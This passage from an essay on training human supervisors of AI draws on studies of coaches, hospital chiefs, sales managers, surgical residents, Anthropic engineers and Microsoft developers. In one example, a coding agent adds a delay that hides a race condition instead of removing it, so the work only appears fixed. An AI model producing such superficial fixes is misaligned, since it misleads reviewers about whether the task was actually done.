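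A firm can't bill a client when a junior reviews an archived contract for practice, so it faces Becker's problem of paying to train someone a rival can hire away. In aviation, trainees pay for their own experience. AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025) puts the rule's cost to an aspiring pilot at $80,000 to $100,000 or more, which keeps out people who can't raise the money. Simulation isn't necessarily cheap either. Hayden and colleagues warn that schools can expect similar results only with realistic equipment and enough trained staff, and Prothero and colleagues found no study that measured the cost.

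Perceptual training could cost much less per person. Chen and colleagues paid participants 15 Australian dollars an hour, so 52 minutes of a learner's time cost 13 dollars. Showing 320 images twice worked as well as showing 640 different ones, so the collection can be smaller. The main expense is building it. For contracts, senior lawyers would have to agree on the faults in each one and remove anything confidential, but a thousand trainees could then use the collection for little more than the cost of ten. A professional body could fund it from membership fees, so that no single firm had to bear the cost of training its rivals' staff.

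That body would also have to decide what to require of trainees. Hours are easy to count, but the American rule gives a pilot the same credit for an hour in a small plane on a clear day as for an hour in bad weather. Requiring trainees to catch a certain share of planted errors instead would let fast learners stop paying for practice sooner and keep anyone from qualifying just by putting in the time.

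## Managers who had and had not done their subordinates' job

Nobody has yet trained a generation of AI supervisors on practice cases alone, so there is no record of how such people perform. But organisations have long put people in charge of work they have never done. Many hospital chief executives never trained as doctors, and some basketball coaches never played in the league where they coach. If these managers do as well as those who once did the work, AI supervisors might not need junior work either.

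Amanda Goodall, a management researcher, and several co-authors have argued that managers who have not done their subordinates' job usually do worse than those who have. Her "expert leader" hypothesis is that an organisation performs better when the person in charge knows its main activity well.

### Coaches who had been star players

In *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) studied 68 head coaches in the NBA, the top American basketball league, over seven seasons from 1996. Each of the 219 observations covers one coach's season with a team. The last two columns of the table cover only the 56 cases in which a coach was new to his team.

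| Coach's playing career | Coaches | Games won, all seasons | Games won, season before he arrived | Games won, his first season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never played in the NBA | 26 | 44.5% | 40.4% | 35.4% |
| Played, but never as an all-star | 26 | 48.8% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| Former all-star | 16 | 53.3% | 46.4% | 49.5% |

Teams coached by former all-stars won nearly nine percentage points more of their games than teams whose coaches had never played in the NBA. The teams that hired all-stars were already winning more, which explains some of the gap. But those teams then improved by about three points, while the teams that hired non-players got worse by five.

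Goodall and colleagues tried to separate the coach's effect from the team's by adjusting for each team's spending on players and, in some analyses, comparing each team with itself under different coaches. Depending on the adjustments, teams coached by a former all-star won 5.9 to 11.4 percentage points more of their games, or about five to nine extra wins in an 82-game season.

They also looked for factors that affect which team a coach works for but have nothing to do with how good the team is, such as whether the coach was born in the team's state. Using these factors raised the estimate to between 17 and 23 points. But one of the strongest was the coach's height, which they set to zero for anyone who hadn't played in the NBA. That variable largely indicates whether a coach had played, so it can't correct for the possibility that better-run teams prefer former players.

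The coaches in the first row knew basketball, and some had probably played in college. At least one of them won the championship in these years, but no former all-star did. So people can reach the top of coaching without having played at the top level, even if they do worse on average.

The number of times a coach had been an all-star also predicted his results better than the number of seasons he had played. If long practice made good coaches, seasons played should predict results at least as well. Great players may have understood the game unusually well from the start, in which case their playing careers partly reflect that understanding rather than cause it.

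### Doctors in charge of hospitals and bosses who could step in

The evidence on hospitals is weaker. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, checked whether the chief executives of the hundred best-rated American hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease) had trained as doctors. Doctors ran 51 of the hundred cancer hospitals, although they ran only 235 of roughly 6,500 hospitals nationwide. In all three lists, hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality scale, about two thirds of a standard deviation.

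Goodall checked that the number of beds didn't explain the difference, but she had data for only one year and acknowledges that top hospitals may be more likely to seek out doctors to run them. The quality score also depends partly on hospitals' reputations among doctors, which a well-known physician in charge might improve. A chief executive doesn't check diagnoses, so even if doctors do run hospitals better, it may be because they recruit good staff or spend money wisely.

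Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, studied ordinary supervisors, though they measured job satisfaction. About 1,600 British workers rated, from 1 to 4, how true it was that their supervisor could do the worker's job if the worker was away. Those who gave the highest rating were about 0.4 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than those who gave the lowest, after adjusting for pay and other factors.

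Most of that gap disappeared when Artz and colleagues added a question about whether supervisors were good at their own jobs. The gap for being able to do the worker's job shrank to less than 0.2 points, while the gap for being good at the supervisor's own job was more than 0.8. In a separate analysis of about 6,000 young Americans, people whose boss had risen through the company or founded it were only about 0.05 points more satisfied on a four-point scale.

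To deal with selection, the researchers followed American workers over time, including some who stayed in the same job at the same workplace. These workers' satisfaction rose when they rated their boss as more competent. But workers having a good year may judge everything more kindly, including their boss. The analysis also used only ratings of how well bosses did their own jobs. And a supervisor whose staff are satisfied can still miss their mistakes.

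### Top sellers who became worse managers

People who are better at a job can even make worse managers. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, which promoted 1,553 of them to manager between 2005 and 2011. The Peter Principle is the idea that organisations keep promoting people who are good at their current job until they reach one they can't do.

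Benson and colleagues judged managers by how much the same salespeople sold under them compared with under other managers, so managers got no credit for inheriting a strong team. Firms were more likely to promote their best sellers, but among the people they promoted, those who had sold more made worse managers. NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that the new managers' subordinates sold less.

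This doesn't mean that being good at selling makes someone a bad manager. Suppose a firm scores its staff from 0 to 10 on selling and on management potential, and promotes anyone whose scores add up to at least 14. Someone with a 10 for selling needs only a 4 for management, but someone with a 5 for selling needs a 9. Among the people the firm promotes, the best sellers will be the worst managers on average, even if the two abilities are unrelated across all its staff.

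To test whether firms set a lower bar for top sellers, Benson and colleagues looked at people who probably became managers only because their firm was promoting many people that month. Among them, too, the better sellers made worse managers. The researchers estimate that managers' average quality, measured by their contribution to subordinates' sales, would be 30% higher if firms promoted people purely for their management potential. Firms may still have good reason not to, since the prospect of promotion encourages everyone to sell.

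All the managers in this study had worked in sales. It shows that skill at the work differs from skill at supervising it, but it can't show that experience is useless, because it doesn't compare these managers with people who had never sold anything. It also doesn't necessarily conflict with the basketball results. An NBA team that hires a coach isn't rewarding him for games he played years ago, so it has less reason to overlook his weaknesses.

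Salespeople who had shared credit with more colleagues on each sale did tend to become better managers. More than 40% of the workers had sold alone for the past year. Benson and colleagues can't say why collaboration matters, but suggest that it may reflect experience with teams or with more complex products. If reviewing unusual contracts or discussing them with colleagues is what prepares people to supervise AI, a law firm that chose supervisors by how many contracts they had reviewed might make a similar mistake to these firms.

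### Mechanics and engineers in Formula One

The closest comparison of people who learned in different ways comes from motor racing. Goodall and Pogrebna (2014), in *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment*, classified 141 leaders of Formula One teams between 1950 and 2011 by their earlier careers. Cars from teams led by former drivers finished in the top three 17% of the time, compared with 16% for former mechanics, 12% for managers from other industries and 8% for engineers with degrees.

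Leaders who had been drivers or mechanics still did better, as a group, than those who had been managers or engineers after adjusting for the team, the track, the year and the number of cars in the race. The adjustment for the team matters because famous teams such as Ferrari tend to do well whoever leads them. Goodall writes in *How to stay in pole position* that a team whose leader had ten years of competitive driving experience had a 16% higher chance of performing well than one whose leader had none.

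The mechanics learned about racing cars by repairing them, while the engineers studied engineering at university. The two groups also learned different things, so comparing their results doesn't by itself show that hands-on learning works better. According to Goodall and Pogrebna, mechanics worked closely with drivers for years, whereas engineers were often further from the track and joined the sport later. On the unadjusted figures, engineers also did worse than managers who knew very little about racing, so a lack of technical knowledge can't be the main reason for their poor results. Perhaps weaker teams were more likely to have engineers in charge.

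None of these researchers compared hands-on learning with another way of gaining the same knowledge. In basketball, that would mean comparing former players with coaches who had never played but had spent years analysing recorded games with an expert. The studies make it plausible that experience of the work helps a manager, but the sales data show that experience alone isn't enough.

### Does managing people resemble supervising AI?

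Some advantages of having done the job matter only when subordinates are people. Goodall and colleagues suggest that former stars may understand basketball better and pass on what they know. But stars may also command the respect of players who earn four to five million dollars a year, or attract better players to the team. Neither would help a lawyer supervise an AI system. Only the knowledge would, and we can't tell from the basketball study how much of the coaches' advantage came from that.

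The results for top sellers may not carry over to supervising AI either. According to a survey that Benson and colleagues cite, sales managers spend more time managing their staff's performance, which requires coaching and leadership, than doing anything else. A top seller who is bad at coaching and leading people could still be excellent at spotting a weak sales proposal written by AI.

Research institutes offer a closer parallel, because their leaders have to judge ideas. Goodall and Pogrebna cite a 1967 study by Andrews and Farris, who found that a leader's technical ability predicted researchers' creative performance better than the leader's skill at motivating them. This fits the experiments in which experienced radiologists were more likely to resist a wrong suggestion. But most early studies of this kind measured leaders and researchers at a single point in time, so good researchers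 may simply have ended up with technically able leaders.

Human subordinates also make it easier to manage work that the manager can't do. The British workers gave their supervisors an average of 3.2 out of 4 for knowing the supervisor's own job, but only 2.5 for being able to do the worker's, so many supervisors apparently manage without that ability. An associate can tell her manager that she wasn't sure about the definition on page 50 and would like a partner to look at it. She also has reason to check her own work, because she could lose her job over a serious mistake. An AI system can express doubt too, but it may sound as confident when it's wrong as when it's right, and a firm can't hold it responsible in the same way.

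Managers of people also often get quick, clear feedback on results. A coach knows within hours whether his team won, and a sales manager can read the monthly figures without knowing how to close a deal. Contract review doesn't provide that kind of feedback. So a law firm's operations manager who isn't a lawyer might run a team of associates very well, because they raise problems and check each other's work, but still be unable to supervise the AI system that replaces them.

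## Fieldwork on trainees and employers' redesigned junior jobs

Career histories show what work a manager once did, but watching trainees at work can give researchers a closer view of how people learn to judge it. The clearest case of a tool that removed trainees' practice comes from surgery. Matthew Beane, who studies how people work with intelligent machines, spent two years comparing how surgical residents learned with and without a robot.

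### Fifteen minutes of a four-hour operation

For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane did fieldwork on robotic and traditional surgery at five hospitals. He observed 94 operations totaling 478 hours, according to his account in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). He then interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 other leading teaching hospitals, including some trainees the surgeons rated as high-performing and some they rated as average.

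Beane (2020), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, describes a senior resident, Kristen, who removes a patient's prostate by traditional surgery. She leads while the senior surgeon guides her, his hands in the patient beside hers. Six months later, she takes part in a robotic prostate operation. The surgeon controls the robot's arms from a console, so he can operate without her. He knows she needs practice, but she would be slower and make more mistakes. She will be lucky to operate for more than 15 of the 240 minutes, and if she slips up, he can take back control by tapping a screen.

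Beane wrote on Robohub that residents at his sites generally spent ten to twenty times less time operating, a cut of 90% to 95%. American duty-hour limits cut surgeons' clinical training by only 10% to 20%. The robot's manufacturer introduced a second console so that surgeons could hand control to a trainee, but residents at these hospitals didn't get notably more time with it. The surgeon was still responsible for the patient and had reason to keep the controls.

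The robot took away the trainee's practice by letting the senior surgeon manage without her help. It makes no decisions, so it wasn't doing her work itself. AI could take away practice in the same way at a law firm, because a partner who gets a list of risky clauses within minutes can finish the review alone, even if she would like to train someone. The case also counts against the idea that juniors learn mainly by being in the room with experts, because most of these residents didn't become competent at robotic surgery even though they were in the room, usually watching the operation on a screen.

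### How a minority learned anyway

The trainees who succeeded did three things that hospitals discouraged or officially didn't allow. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training. They rehearsed away from real operations. They operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although hospital policy required more.

Urology had the most experience with robots, so some urology residents got that last kind of practice by rotating into departments where the senior surgeons were less proficient with them. Those surgeons knew that experts had trained the residents, so they let them operate and sometimes asked for their advice. Beane adds that these surgeons were less able to notice when the residents' robotic work fell short. Even for senior surgeons, general surgical experience apparently wasn't enough to supervise someone using an unfamiliar tool.

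Residents also learned from scrub technicians, who pass instruments and prepare patients. The best technicians had paid close attention during thousands of procedures and could tell a resident whether the pressure in the abdomen was unusual. They don't perform the surgery, so they must have learned this largely by watching and assisting. A chief of urology told Beane, "Watching movies does not make you an actor", but watching may still teach people to notice a problem, even if it can't teach them to fix it.

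Beane doesn't recommend copying the successful residents, because their unsupervised practice put patients at risk and he found that their ways of learning contributed to overspecialisation and a shortage of experts relative to demand. He recommends letting trainees struggle with real work rather than simulated work. But his study didn't compare the two, and the successful residents had also rehearsed away from patients.

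Fieldwork like this is good at showing how trainees lose practice. Beane could see who held the controls and compare the same profession with and without the robot. But his fieldwork can't show how common the problem is, since 18 leading hospitals aren't a random sample. It also can't show that the three practices caused the residents' success, because more talented or determined residents may have been more likely to seek extra practice and to do well with whatever practice they got.

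The problem may also be temporary. Beane's 2017 thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, suggests that such rule-bending is especially important in the first ten to twenty years after a major technical change. Hospitals have since started to redesign the official training. Residents at Stanford must complete online modules, simulator training and operations as a bedside assistant before they sit at an active console, according to Stanford Surgery's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025). Glasgow's *Residents Build Robotic Surgery Skills in Intensive Hands-On Course* (2026) describes an eight-hour course at the University of Colorado in which 16 residents trained in groups of four, with two robots per group. If they shared the robots equally, each had up to four hours at the controls, as much as Kristen might get in sixteen operations. Hospitals would have to compare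 how well residents operate with and without such courses to find out whether they work.

### Junior bankers and their software

Beane also describes fieldwork by Callen Anthony of New York University that is closer to office work with AI. At one investment bank, junior analysts increasingly just pulled reports from software that collects companies' financial data, and senior partners used the reports to value the companies. This saved the partners time and kept juniors from making mistakes in work that clients would see.

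One group ignored the new arrangement, and its juniors did the analysis alongside the partners. This took longer and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch. But the juniors learned how to manage a whole valuation, and the group discovered that different software packages' valuations of the same company sometimes differed by billions of dollars. Beane thinks the group might never have noticed this discrepancy if the juniors had only pulled reports.

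So keeping juniors in the analysis both trained them and helped expose a fault in the software's output. But this was one group at one bank, and someone with much less training could have found the discrepancy by running two packages on the same company. Working out which valuation was right would have taken more expertise.

### Anthropic's engineers on their own skills

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of work with its coding agent, Claude Code. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work. But more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to it, so they were doing a lot of checking.

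Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it. One employee worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to code alone. Another said that engineers who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of irrelevant code but gradually learn how the whole system works. Claude can take them straight to the fault, so they learn less about the rest of the system.

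Experienced staff thought their past practice helped them. A senior engineer said they mainly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had developed by doing software engineering "the hard way". A security engineer recalled Claude once proposing a clever but dangerous solution, the kind a very talented junior might suggest. According to Anthropic, only someone with judgement and experience would have recognised the danger.

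Other employees weren't worried. One said the fear of getting rusty assumes that coding will someday go back to how it was. But an engineer who never writes code again may still need to understand it to review it. Another admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary, which a beginner who never had them can't do.

Some senior engineers also got fewer questions from junior colleagues, who asked Claude instead. One found this sad but believed the juniors got better answers and learned faster. If so, AI was replacing some of the mentoring without slowing their learning. But seniors who hear fewer questions have fewer chances to notice what juniors have misunderstood.

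These are employees' opinions, collected by the company that makes Claude, and nobody tested the employees' skills. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* wasn't anonymous and begins by asking for the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have led people to exaggerate Claude's benefits, and that people with strong views were probably more likely to respond. It also cites a METR study in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. People who misjudge their own speed may well misjudge whether their skills are declining. The interviews therefore give a plausible account of how engineers might lose the ability to supervise AI, but they don't show that any have.

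### What experienced developers do when they oversee agents

Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues show in more detail where coding experience might help. They spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Developers set limits for an agent in advance, planned the work with it, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the result. Most rarely watched, perhaps because they gave agents small, quick tasks.

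The study didn't compare developers with different amounts of experience, but some of these activities seem to require more experience than others. A developer writing a list of things an agent must never delete mostly needs to know what mistakes agents make, which she can learn by using them. Planning takes more knowledge of software. The developers divided projects into pieces they could test separately, questioned the agent's design choices, and had to think of requirements nobody had written down, such as security. When an agent kept misunderstanding the task, one developer wrote the crucial code by hand and gave it to the agent to build on.

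Their experience helped less with unfamiliar libraries and languages. One developer said they usually had to trust the model when it used a library they didn't know. Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". The feature worked, but the case suggests that even skilled programmers may have little basis for judging code in a language they barely know.

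Reviewing was also harder because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent quite a bit of time working out how the agent's program worked in order to make a very small change, such as a different font size. A firm that hires only experienced people would still have this problem.

### A preceptor for every three to five juniors

In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, two senior technology executives at Microsoft, propose a new kind of junior job and give an example of what juniors need to learn. A program was crashing because of a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which different parts of the program run. A coding agent added a short delay, which can hide the fault in tests without removing it. A junior might think the agent had fixed the problem.

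They want companies to pair juniors with preceptors, senior engineers trained to teach. Each preceptor would work with three to five juniors on real products for at least a year. The juniors would write prompts, debug and review code alongside the preceptor, who would explain the reasoning behind each decision. By default, the juniors' AI assistant would ask them questions before writing any code, and preceptors could read the chat logs to see what juniors had misunderstood. An assistant that holds back answers may avoid harm without helping juniors learn much more, as with the pupils in Turkey, so the preceptor may matter more than the assistant's settings.

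The employer pays for all this. Russinovich and Hanselman accept that juniors will initially reduce a team's output, and want juniors to have an almost unlimited AI budget. But a rival that trains nobody can hire the juniors once they are trained, which is the problem Becker described. LeadDev suggests that companies will have to see mentoring as a way to keep staff. That could work if juniors stay out of loyalty or because they have become especially useful to that company, but the employer can't rely on it to recover the cost.

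The teaching also takes up senior engineers' time. Traditional teams often have about ten juniors per lead engineer, so 100 leads who each taught three to five juniors would have 300 to 500 at a time instead of 1,000. If the juniors learned faster and moved up sooner, the company might still produce as many experts. Nobody can tell yet, because the article is a proposal and reports no results. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes it as a peer-reviewed opinion piece.

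### Residencies for office workers

The Brookings op-ed proposes going further by making learning the main purpose of the job. Junior lawyers would eventually lead cases, and a mentor would discuss their choices with them afterwards. Junior consultants would attend client presentations from their first day, watch how senior colleagues handle objections, and later take the lead.

Only firms that automate entry-level roles would pay into the common training fund, so someone would have to decide which of a firm's missing junior jobs were lost to automation. The disputes over payroll data show how hard that is. The op-ed also mentions a British scheme that avoids this difficulty. Larger employers there pay a levy based on their payroll, regardless of why they hire fewer beginners, and can reclaim it only by spending it on approved training.

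Foundations could pay for shared curricula, and governments could place young people in legal aid organisations or public agencies. A legal aid office might be a good place to learn, since it probably has more clients than it can serve and could use a beginner's help even if AI does some of the work. The op-ed doesn't describe a pilot of any of these proposals.

### IBM's new entry-level jobs

In February 2026, IBM's human resources chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced that the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. By June, IBM said it was doing so (Fortune, 2026). According to IBM, she argued that without new beginners there would be no pipeline in three to five years. The company pays for the jobs itself and expects to benefit from the experts it trains. But PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles* cites a Bloomberg report that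 IBM declined to disclose the hiring figures, so outsiders can't tell whether tripling means hundreds of extra jobs or thousands.

LaMoreaux said AI can do most of what entry-level jobs involved two or three years earlier, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that junior software engineers now spend less time on routine coding and more with customers, and that junior human resources staff step in when a chatbot falls short instead of answering every question themselves. Junior developers also write, test and document code with AI.

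These jobs may not provide the practice that the old ones did. A junior engineer can learn from customers what the software is for, which would help her specify what an AI system should build, but not how to recognise a delay that hides a race condition. The human resources staff supervise a chatbot from the start. They may get plenty of practice if it passes them the hardest questions, or learn little if they never see the answers it got wrong.

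IBM's announcement includes no measurements of this. The company could give the same flawed AI-written program to engineers who started in the redesigned jobs and engineers who started in the old ones, testing each group after three years at the company. If the new group found as many of the faults, IBM would have shown that beginners don't need much of the routine coding.
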